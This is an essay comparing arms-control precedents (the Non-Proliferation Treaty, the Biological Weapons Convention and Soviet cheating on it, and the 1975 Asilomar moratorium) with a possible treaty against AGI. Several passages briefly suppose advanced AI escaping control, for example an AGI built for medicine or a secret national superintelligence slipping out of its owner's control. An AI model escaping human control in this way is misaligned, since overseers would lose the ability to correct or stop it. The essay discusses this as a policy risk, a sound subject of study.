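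Iran may be the next to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Tehran in October as undecided, while the United States continued to wage war on it. The IAEA had voted on September 9 to refer Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations. On November 12 Iran's Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, called on the authorities to consider withdrawal, according to *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for a Review of Leaving the NPT* (Diao and Shadati, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. By November 23 members of parliament had registered bills on withdrawal, according to *Iran's Parliament Is Ready to Formalise Withdrawal from the NPT* (Tserkovny, 2026). If Iran leaves, the treaty will have lost a second member that it was meant to restrain, and other governments may conclude that they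 would be safer having nuclear weapons than accepting inspections.

### A few is different from none

DAL wrote the 2025 post in response to accounts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which proposes to stop dangerous AI with a treaty. Scott Alexander had described the plan as borrowed from the way the world handles nuclear weapons. DAL considers the NPT a success by the standards of 1963 and still thinks it a poor model, mainly for two reasons. (The post also argues that AI is worth much more money than nuclear weapons and is harder to monitor.)

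One reason is that the great powers already had the bomb and, like members of a cartel, shared an interest in keeping others out. DAL argues that the NPT worked only because it didn't require them to give up anything important. They did not do what its article on disarmament required.

The United States did have to give something up to get the NPT. In 1963 it was promoting a NATO nuclear force that would have given West Germany and other allies a share in controlling the weapons. The Soviet Union objected fiercely, and Washington had to drop the idea before the two could agree on the treaty. But giving up a plan to share weapons is a small sacrifice compared with giving up the weapons. The United States and China, the two countries closest to building AGI, would have to give up the most under a treaty against it, so the Baruch Plan is a closer precedent than the NPT.

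DAL's other reason is that a treaty against AGI has to keep the number of builders at zero. The NPT, by contrast, could survive North Korea's bomb because the existing nuclear powers could deter North Korea from using it.

### Cheating from 1,000 and cheating from zero

The zero limit also raises the reward for cheating. DAL compares a treaty that allows each side 1,000 warheads with one that allows none. A side that secretly builds 800 extra warheads gains little under the first treaty, where it has 1,800 against 1,000, but may be able to dominate the world under the second, where its rival has none.

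The difference is how many warheads the victim has left. Suppose the cheater attacks first and destroys 95 per cent of the other side's warheads, which is generous to the attacker because many of them are on submarines at sea. A victim that started with 1,000 would still have 50, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. Under a limit of 20 it would have one left, and under a limit of zero it could not retaliate.

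| Limit for each side | The cheater's total | Left to the victim if 95 per cent are destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,800 | 50 |
| 20 | 820 | 1 |
| 0 | 800 | 0 |

A low limit also makes useful cheating easier to hide. Under a total ban, a few dozen secret warheads might be enough, but if each side could keep 1,000, a cheater would need many hundreds more to make any difference and would have to hide the missiles and bases that go with them.

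Inspectors therefore have to be better when the limit is stricter. If a cheater gains G by succeeding and loses C if inspectors catch it in time, cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of being caught is greater than G / (G + C). Inspectors need to catch more than half of all attempts if the gain equals the penalty, more than 90 per cent if it is nine times the penalty, and more than 99 per cent if it is ninety-nine times the penalty. The IAEA's target of 90 to 95 per cent would be adequate for a gain of nine to nineteen times the penalty, but would fall well short if the gain were control of the world.

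The example does exaggerate how easily a cheater could win in a world without nuclear weapons. Even the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. If the world had only recently disarmed, other states would also know how to rebuild their weapons and could start as soon as they discovered the cheating. States that kept an AI treaty could respond in the same way, since they would still have chips and researchers. However, much would depend on how quickly they could catch up with a cheater whose AI was already helping to build better AI.

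### Aschenbrenner, Cowen and an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called any arms control equilibrium around the arrival of superintelligence "extremely unstable", because breakout is too easy and the fear that others will attempt it is too great. In his view, Cold War treaties were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other even with a crash programme. He thinks stability breaks down when the permitted numbers are very low or when technology is changing fast. AI would have both problems if a lead of a few months were decisive.

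The second condition matters for treaties that set a ceiling above zero. An agreement that let every country keep today's AI systems would avoid the problem of a zero limit, but a country that cheated could still pull ahead quickly, starting from those systems.

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to win the race by a healthy margin, ideally about two years, and to spend some of that lead on safety. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China and others a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs, in return for non-proliferation. He says the United States took this path with nuclear weapons, and that it is the only one shown to work.

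Cowen reaches much the same position. He sees a choice between an American lead, after which the United States hopefully enforces good enough rules on everyone else, and a collusive agreement among all nations to stop. He thinks the first is obviously better, though he says he isn't arguing the point in that post, and concludes that the more we worry about safety, the more reason America has to go first. This follows if the danger is that the wrong people will have AGI, but not if the danger is that nobody can control it, because an American system that escaped would be as deadly as a Chinese one.

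Both writers are right that American power has held the NPT together, but the treaty did not come from an American victory. By 1968 the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for almost twenty years and was close to matching the American missile force. The two governments negotiated the text, and it could not take effect until both they and Britain had ratified it. The NPT is therefore better evidence that two rivals can agree to restrain other countries than that a winner can impose terms on a loser.

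The historian Niall Ferguson's proposal is closer to this history. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) wants the United States and China to use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop the spread of systems like Anthropic's Mythos, which is unusually good at breaking into computers. He admits that the nuclear version "threatens in our time to unravel". He also notes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but thinks China should want talks now because it is behind and vulnerable. Such a deal could keep dangerous tools from criminals and small states, but it would not by itself stop the United States or China from building a system it could not control.

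### What the defenders of a treaty reply

A reader of DAL's post replied that every great power has an interest in a ban, as long as it binds the others. None of them wants to die, and even one that hoped to cheat would want the smaller powers to obey. The reader thinks the nuclear powers never had much more common interest than that.

How tempted governments would be to cheat depends on what they believe about AI. The 800 hidden warheads in DAL's example would at least stay under their owner's control, but a secret superintelligence might not. Suppose that a government considers extinction nine times as bad as world dominance would be good. Breaking out of the treaty is then worth the gamble only if the government thinks the chance of extinction is below 10 per cent. A government that shared Yudkowsky's view of the risk would gain nothing by cheating and would need only some assurance that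 others shared that view. One that thought the risk was 5 per cent would be tempted, and the treaty would need inspectors and penalties to keep it from cheating. Aschenbrenner assumes that governments alert enough to take the danger seriously will also see the power they could gain from superintelligence, but he does not consider what they would do if they thought that nobody could gain it.

The same reader argued that a treaty only has to delay what it bans. The NPT has done this well even where it eventually failed. Thirteen years passed between North Korea's first notice of withdrawal and its first nuclear test. DAL answers, as Yudkowsky and Bensinger do, that the computing power needed for dangerous AI will keep falling, so the delay would eventually end. The reader accepted that the pause would be temporary and that people would have to use it quickly.

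Finally, the reader argued that the world has not tried very hard at non-proliferation compared with other things it cares about. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022. Ferguson mentions estimates of up to $9 trillion in capital spending on AI over five years, or about 12,000 times as much per year. Money alone would not have made the NPT airtight, since a lack of authority to search hampered the inspectors in Iraq more than a lack of funds did. The inspection budget also excludes the most expensive parts of enforcement, such as spy satellites, sanctions and wars. Still, the comparison suggests that states could afford a much larger inspectorate for AI if they wanted one.

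### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though no treaty that the nuclear powers have signed forbids them to. In his Nobel lecture on this fact, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Thomas Schelling (2005) recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically cut their arsenals. The claim appeared on the front page of the *New York Times*, and nobody seemed to find it extravagant. The powers kept building weapons during that decade, and there was no nuclear war.

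Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other. It doesn't explain why the United States didn't use them in Korea and Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, where the enemy had none. Schelling attributes much of this restraint to a taboo against using them. In 1953 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, complained about the taboo and wanted to remove it. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". But in 1964 President Johnson said there was no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon, and that after nineteen years of restraint any use would be a political decision of the highest order.

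The nuclear taboo was strong partly because the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was so clear. Some nuclear bombs are smaller than the largest conventional ones, but people refused to make exceptions for them because they saw no natural place to stop after the first. They were just as firm about peaceful nuclear explosions. The NPT had promised its members the benefits of such explosions, yet in the 1970s American arms controllers unanimously dismissed a plan to generate clean electricity from tiny nuclear blasts underground. They feared that even useful explosions would make nuclear weapons seem normal.

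Rivals also restrained themselves without admitting it. In the 1960s Moscow officially denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear, but it spent heavily on aircraft that would be useful only in a non-nuclear war. NATO was also strengthening its conventional forces. Schelling counts this as real arms control, more important than any East–West agreement of the Cold War except possibly the ABM Treaty.

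This history is a reason to doubt claims that an AI race is inevitable. But the nuclear taboo has a serious weakness as a model for restraining AGI, because it covers only the use of a weapon, and AGI may be dangerous before anyone uses it. Nobody has yet found a line in AI development as obvious as the one between nuclear and conventional explosions. The taboo also developed after Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear attack does.

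Schelling wondered whether the record was an achievement or stunning good fortune, and warned that the taboo might not survive. Luck could explain the record. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent a year, the world would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty-one years, so Snow almost certainly overestimated the risk. But if the chance had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long.

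## What happened to a weapons ban without verification?

The Biological Weapons Convention bans its members from having germ weapons but assigns nobody to check compliance. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it in 1972, and then ran the largest germ weapons programme in history while a member. Pessimists about AI treaties have no stronger example of cheating. It is rather weak evidence that states would cheat as easily on a treaty with inspectors, but the convention's later history gives reason to doubt that states will agree to inspections of dual-use technology.

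### How the ban came about

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of germ weapons, and many of the states that joined it reserved the right to use them against an enemy who used them first. Japan, which had signed but not ratified the protocol, used germ weapons in China during the Second World War. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also had germ weapons programmes.

Until the late 1960s, negotiators always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. In 1968 Britain, which had given up its own biological weapons, proposed a separate treaty on them, where agreement looked easier. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme without asking for anything in return. CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, calls his decision highly unusual and unanticipated. The United States destroyed its stocks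 in 1971 and 1972.

The Soviet Union opposed the British idea until 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final wording between them. According to CISSM, they deleted two important parts of the British draft, a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification. States began signing the convention on April 10, 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It now has 189 members (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

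### What the treaty bans

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also may not have weapons or equipment designed to deliver them. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, so it also covers any that scientists create later. It does not restrict research. Its main article does not mention use, but the members agreed in 1996 that using germ weapons would violate the treaty.

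The ban therefore depends on purpose, so a vaccine factory may grow a dangerous germ that a weapons factory may not. The Soviet Union broke the letter of the treaty, although people sometimes argue online that it didn't, because it could have relabelled everything as biodefence. The test is whether a peaceful or protective purpose justifies what a state is doing, and no label could justify preparing germs for long-range missiles. But to apply that test, an outsider has to work out what a laboratory is for.

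A purpose test would suit AGI badly, because an AGI that a company built to cure diseases could escape control just as easily as one that an army built. A treaty would probably have to forbid systems above some level of capability or compute regardless of their purpose, much as Oppenheimer's group wanted to forbid national uranium mines in 1946. Members would give up more of the peaceful benefits than they do under the Biological Weapons Convention, but inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions.

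### Why it has no inspections

Verifying a ban on germ weapons was, and still is, technically difficult. James Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that earlier efforts considered restricting breweries, because brewing equipment can also grow germs for weapons. Weapons facilities don't look unusual from space, and even inside them it is hard to tell peaceful work from military work. *Biological Weapons Convention*, an encyclopedia article, adds that a state can destroy its germs quickly, so even inspectors who arrive at short notice may find nothing. Germs are also harder to track than plutonium, which inspectors can count and weigh, because a stock of germs can be regrown from a tiny sample.

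An invented example shows how dual-use facilities make inspection difficult. Suppose that 10,000 laboratories and factories in the world could make germ weapons, that 10 of them do, and that an inspection flags 90 per cent of the guilty sites and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. Inspectors who visited every site would flag 9 guilty sites and about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than 2 per cent of the suspects would be guilty. If only 100 data centres were large enough to train the most advanced AI, and one of them was breaking the rules, the same inspection would produce about six suspects, and inspectors could examine them all thoroughly. This advantage would disappear if ordinary computers became good enough to train such AI.

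Governments also cared less about germ weapons than about nuclear ones. Nixon told an aide, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," and privately called the convention a "jackass treaty". American intelligence agencies did not much fear a Soviet germ attack. The United States had already given up its own germ weapons, so it seemed to lose nothing by accepting even an unverified Soviet promise.

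The third reason was haste. American officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse inspectors on its territory, as it had since the Baruch Plan. Because the two governments left inspections out, they had a treaty ready to sign about a year after Moscow changed its position. If they had insisted on inspections, they would probably have had no treaty.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. It was starting a massive expansion of that work when it signed the convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. From 1973, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that passed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Wasil and colleagues put its staff at more than 50,000, spread over many research and production sites. The Soviet Union was also one of the treaty's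 three official custodians, with the United States and Britain.

Some former Soviet biologists later explained their country's cheating by saying that intelligence officers had hinted the Americans were probably cheating too, since a treaty without verification would otherwise have no point. They may have been excusing themselves, but the reasoning makes sense. The United States had stopped but had no way to prove it. Inspections would have protected the honest side from false suspicion as well as catching the dishonest one. They would likewise protect a country that had stopped training larger AI systems.

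In April 1979, anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, after a leak from a military facility there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The number of deaths is uncertain, partly because the KGB took away hospital records. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson interviewed families in the early 1990s and identified 66 deaths. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* puts the number at more than 100.

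American officials suspected the truth by 1980 and said so in public, but they could not prove it. Meselson found the story about meat plausible for years before his own research disproved it. The convention lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, but this offered little help because the Soviet Union had a veto there.

The proof came from defectors. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had run a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. On May 15, 1990, the United States and Britain formally accused the Soviet government of breaking the convention, according to University of Maryland (2013) slides on the programme's history. Biopreparat and the Soviet commission in charge of military industry wrote the reply. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who delivered it to the foreign ministry, later called it "a lie from beginning to end" in a memoir. Alibek defected to the United States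 in 1992, the same year that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

Defectors are a slow way to verify a treaty. If Biopreparat employed an average of 25,000 people between 1973 and 1989, its staff did about 400,000 person-years of work before a defector exposed it. At that rate, a secret AI project with 1,000 staff would run for 400 years before a defector exposed it. One event is a very poor basis for a rate, and Soviet biologists could not travel freely or change employers as AI researchers do. But a government determined to cheat on an AI treaty could impose the same restrictions on its own researchers.

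Some doubts about the Soviet biological weapons programme remained even after it was exposed. In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit each other's facilities. David Kelly, a British expert who took part, thought the visits had provided evidence of Soviet cheating from 1975 to 1991, but that the agreement "failed dramatically" because Russia would not fully account for what it had done. The visits soon stopped. Vladimir Putin later went back to denying that an offensive programme had ever existed, according to New Paradigms Forum. Russia says it has no biological weapons, but Western officials still have doubts, according to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*.

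### The protocol that failed in 2001

The members first tried to make up for the lack of inspections by exchanging information. Since 1987 they have been supposed to submit annual reports on matters such as their high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks, but nobody checks them. In a January 2024 paper, the United States (2024) said that these measures promote transparency but "do not constitute verification".

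In 1991, after the Gulf War drew attention to Iraq's germ weapons, the treaty's members asked a group of experts to study whether verification was technically possible. The Ad Hoc Group then negotiated a protocol, or supplementary treaty, from 1995 to 2001. The protocol would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, let an international organisation visit some of them, and allowed investigations when one member accused another.

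Cross (2021) recounts that the negotiators' early drafts used the word "verification", but people strongly resisted it because they thought it promised more than anyone could deliver for dual-use biology. The final draft omitted the word and referred to transparency dozens of times.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said the proposals would let a country hide significant work "in legitimately undeclared facilities". American officials also feared that visits would expose drug companies' trade secrets and details of biodefence work. Both objections can apply to the same scheme, because inspectors may have to see an innocent company's most valuable processes in order to clear it.

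Washington's refusal ended the negotiation, although most of the other governments wanted to continue. In 2006 the members instead set up an Implementation Support Unit, which helps with meetings and paperwork. It has three full-time staff according to Wasil and colleagues, or four according to the Indian research institute IDSA (2023). IDSA puts the convention's budget for 2023 at $2.1 million, including the cost of its meetings. The IAEA spends about seventy times as much on nuclear verification alone.

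### Trump's proposal and the talks of 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Russian accusations that the United States and Ukraine were working on biological weapons helped prompt this, according to *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024). Without inspectors, nobody could settle those accusations in a way that everyone would accept.

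On September 23, 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea brilliant. The United States had already told the working group in 2023 that it was open to possible negotiations on a supplementary agreement. The speech was therefore a less abrupt change than suggested by *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025), which described it as a break with decades of American reluctance.

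Nobody has explained what the system would be. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on the subject, and that his government published no plan. That December, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva to elaborate. The first question on its flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed ways AI might help, such as filling in the annual reports and flagging worrying research. He discussed verification itself only in his last paragraph, without connecting it to AI there.

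AI could probably do some useful work for the convention. Fluegel suggests that it could scan public information for hints of secret programmes. But he reports that no expert expects AI to solve the verification problem by itself, and better analysis still can't show what is inside a building that the owner has not opened. INSS's *Strategic Insights* adds that states could use the same tools to evade the checks. It would also matter who built the system, because governments that distrust the United States would have little reason to accept an accusation based on American software if they could not examine how it reached its conclusion.

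The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025. By the end of its session in August 2026, about 93.5 per cent of the draft had at least informal agreement, and almost all the points on compliance and verification were settled, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But those points mostly list what another working group would discuss, and American diplomats had questioned whether the results could be legally binding. No part of the text is final until every member accepts all of it. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls, the rules on exporting biological materials and equipment, as still deeply contested.

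The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on December 7, 2026, with five working days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the delegates to reach consensus that week. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that the process might collapse if they didn't. If they succeed, a conference in 2027 can adopt the report, and negotiators can start working out verification measures more than half a century after the treaty took effect.

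Much of the difficulty comes from the rule that everyone must agree. If each of 189 members independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99¹⁸⁹, or about 15 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for two members. Real governments follow each other's lead, so the true figure for 189 could be much higher or lower. James Lewis therefore argues that talks on AI should start outside the United Nations with few participants, though he thinks an agreement without China would have limited value.

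### Would states cheat on an AI treaty in the same way?

The pessimist's case is strong, though limited. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and broke it on an enormous scale for its first sixteen years, and when the United States and Britain found out, they protested privately. South Africa also ran a smaller secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member. The response in 1990 gives no support to the hope, held by some, that nobody would dare to break a vital AI treaty because the other great powers would respond with nuclear war. However, the United States and Britain did not think that Soviet germ weapons threatened their survival, and they might react very differently to a secret AGI.

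Defenders of the convention reply that most states never built germ weapons. CBW Events makes this point and credits the treaty with a major part in preventing the spread that many commentators had feared. Lewis has a simpler explanation, which is that germ weapons are easy to make but unpredictable, hard to deliver and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy. He claims that they have been used only in an attack on salad bars and one on a subway, but this overlooks Japan's attacks in China and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. (The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used nerve gas.) He is right, though, that armies have found germ weapons disappointing. The United States gave them up before the treaty, so it is hard to say how many other countries the treaty held back.

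This makes the reply weak when applied to AGI. Governments and companies expect AGI to be extremely useful, so a state's willingness to give up a weapon it did not much want does not show that it would give up AGI.

Another reply is that the norm against germ weapons survived the cheating. The Soviet government never claimed a right to have them. It hid them, lied about them and later admitted part of the truth, and no government today says that it has any. The norm also made the weapons less useful to the cheat, because a country cannot deter its enemies with an arsenal that it denies having. Secrecy would reduce the value of an AGI much less, because its owner could use it for research, espionage or business without telling anyone where the results came from. A norm against AGI would also not make one that escaped control any safer.

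The best reply is that this case is evidence for verification rather than against treaties. Wasil and colleagues draw this lesson by contrasting the Biological Weapons Convention with agreements that have inspectors, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They conclude that an AI agreement would need robust means of detecting violations. The Soviet Union cheated on a treaty without inspections, which is little evidence of what it would have done under inspection. In 1987 it accepted inspectors for its intermediate-range missiles, and it then destroyed the missiles.

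A sceptic can answer that governments left out inspections in 1971 because the Soviet Union would have refused them, and that the United States turned down a weaker scheme thirty years later. If rivals will not accept verification, telling them to add it does not help much. The strength of this answer depends on why they refused. Germ weapons were unusually hard to check, so governments were being asked to give up a lot of secrecy for little assurance. If training advanced AI still requires large data centres, inspectors could offer more assurance for each secret they saw. Governments would also have more reason to insist on inspections. Nixon could ignore Soviet cheating because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on, but a country that kept an AGI treaty while its rival cheated might have nothing comparable.

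For the same reason, an unverified AI treaty could be worse than none. It would slow down the governments that complied and let those that cheated get ahead. The United States took that risk with biological weapons and suffered little harm, mainly because the weapons were of little use.

### The dispute over AI "red lines"

In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. These would be limits that no AI system or developer should cross. The campaign cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as precedents. It argued that governments had negotiated both at the height of the Cold War, "proving that cooperation is possible despite mutual ...".

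A reader objected in an online discussion that the convention was a bad example because it had no verification, and the Soviet Union had lied about its programme from the beginning and expanded it straight after signing. One of the campaign's organisers replied that they knew about the problem, which was why their call mentioned enforcement and verification. He thought an "IAEA for AI" with the power to inspect companies would already help tremendously, and promised to see whether they could add a caveat to their FAQ.

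The campaign's sentence is defensible if read narrowly. The convention proves that hostile governments can negotiate and ratify a ban on a whole class of weapons, though they did so during the détente of the early 1970s, when relations were much better than at the height of the Cold War. But "cooperation" suggests that they also kept their promises, and one of the two main parties did not. A reader who learns about Biopreparat afterwards may well trust the rest of the argument less.

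The organiser's answer was good, but it makes the convention a warning about how to write a treaty, which is how Wasil and colleagues use it. The campaign then needs another example to show that rivals keep their agreements. The NPT is a somewhat better example, since it has inspectors and no member has built a bomb without first leaving the treaty. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles is even closer to what the campaign wants, because both sides gave up weapons they already had.

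## What did the Asilomar moratorium achieve?

Like the ban on germ weapons, the Asilomar moratorium had no inspectors, but biologists kept to it. After about seven months they resumed most of the experiments they had put off, under safety rules that the American government loosened over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. The organisers wanted to make the research safe rather than end it, and they largely succeeded, though sceptics are right that the halt was brief and narrow. We learn much less from it about whether scientists would give up valuable research for good.

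### What biologists feared

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to cut DNA with enzymes and join pieces from different species. They could put a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy when they divide, so one altered bacterium soon became billions. They usually used *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

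In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals. The obvious next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor, called Berg to object that bacteria with cancer genes might end up in people's intestines. Berg was annoyed, but after talking to colleagues he could not say that the risk was zero, and he put off the experiment. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* adds that he worried about newcomers to the field, many of whom were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had never learned to handle germs safely.

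Berg's restraint soon mattered less. At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to make recombinant DNA, and other laboratories began asking for the plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of them planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment Berg had given up, and Berg recalled being "really shocked".

### The letter of July 1974

The National Academy of Sciences asked Berg to lead a committee, which published a letter in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974. The eleven signatories included Boyer, his collaborator Stanley Cohen, and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

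- making plasmids that would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The letter asked scientists only to think carefully before joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. It acknowledged that its concerns were judgments about potential dangers, based on few experiments.

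Katja Grace studied the moratorium for MIRI seven years before her essay on slowing AI. In *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace (2015) found that some scientists disagreed with the moratorium but that all of them observed it. Her evidence includes Berg's own account, and nobody was checking compliance, so her finding means only that nobody is known to have broken it. That is still fairly strong evidence of compliance, because academic biologists do experiments in order to publish them, and a scientist who broke the moratorium could not have claimed credit without revealing the violation.

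### How the conference matched precautions to risk

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975, with several lawyers and 16 journalists. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the legal scholar Alexander Capron, who attended, remembers people lining up at a payphone to tell colleagues about the advances they had just heard of. On the last evening, the law professor Roger Dworkin explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if the research injured someone. According to Grace, this frightened the audience into producing recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they did not think the conference would reach a consensus, but the participants insisted on voting and overwhelmingly supported the recommendations. Watson and Cohen voted against them, though both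 had signed the letter.

The main principle was that the strength of the containment should match the estimated risk. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, described four levels:

- Minimal risk called for ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench.
- Low risk added a ban on sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that might release droplets.
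- Moderate risk added gloves, air pressure low enough to keep germs from drifting out, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory.
- High risk required air locks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, and showers on the way out.

The conference left some restrictions in place. Scientists were still expected to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, experiments with toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products. Work with tumour-virus DNA could resume, but most of it required weakened bacteria that nobody had finished developing, so those experiments were delayed well beyond the conference. Watson later put his own wait at a couple of years.

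### The NIH guidelines and their relaxation

NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They turned the four levels into physical standards called P1 to P4 and added three grades of weakened bacteria. In the middle grade, on average only one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. A dense culture holds about a billion bacteria per millilitre, so if somebody poured 10 litres down the drain, about 100,000 would survive. Laboratories therefore still needed physical barriers and limits on volume.

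The NIH rules came barely in time. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, who was the director of NIH, writes that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". He had an interest in showing that his rules were necessary, but he was also well placed to know. If he was right, researchers' goodwill lasted less than two years before it needed an institution's backing.

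The guidelines were mandatory only for researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced a dozen bills to regulate the research. The proposals ranged from licences to a complete moratorium, and none became law.

NIH found it harder to loosen the rules than to write them. Fredrickson thought the rules needed revision within six months, but they included no procedure for revising them, and the new version, which exempted many experiments, took effect only in January 1979. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly, according to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain.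 David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, proposed turning the remaining rules into a voluntary code, but the advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

### Why scientists obeyed

Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that so few people did recombinant DNA research in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The researchers read the same journals and went to the same conferences, and a telephone call from a colleague had been enough to make Berg halt his experiment.

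Most of the researchers also depended on the same funder, but this better explains why they obeyed the guidelines than why they obeyed the moratorium, which no funder enforced. The moratorium was less demanding. It covered only two types of experiment, partly because the committee thought a short list would be easier for others to accept, and it was meant to last only until a meeting that everyone knew was coming.

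Little money was at stake yet. The drug company Eli Lilly sent people to Asilomar because it hoped to make insulin with recombinant bacteria, but human trials did not begin until 1980. Berg believes that proposals for a ban later lost support because of the prospect of commercial products. He therefore advises scientists worried about their research to find common cause with the public before companies become involved.

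The people asking for the halt were also giving something up. Berg had dropped his own experiment, and Boyer and Cohen had invented the method everybody wanted to use, so nobody could easily accuse them of trying to hold back rivals. They also had a selfish motive, since many scientists feared that Congress would regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. All these conditions were present at once, so we can't tell from this case which were necessary.

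### Grace's case study

Grace wanted to know whether efforts to prepare for dangerous AI were unrealistically ambitious. She compared them with Asilomar on six features that might make such efforts likely to fail. The danger from recombinant DNA was fairly new, though less so than the danger from AI. It was complicated to reason about, and scientists could not safely learn by making mistakes. Most of the precautions, other than better laboratory habits, would have been useless if the danger was not real. Grace found the cases fairly similar in these respects.

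Grace found two large differences between Asilomar and work on AI risk. Many of the most respected scientists in molecular biology led the Asilomar effort, while in 2015 AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk. Asilomar also dealt with experiments that people could already do, whereas those preparing for AI expected the danger to be at least fifteen years away. She found no sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for a danger so distant.

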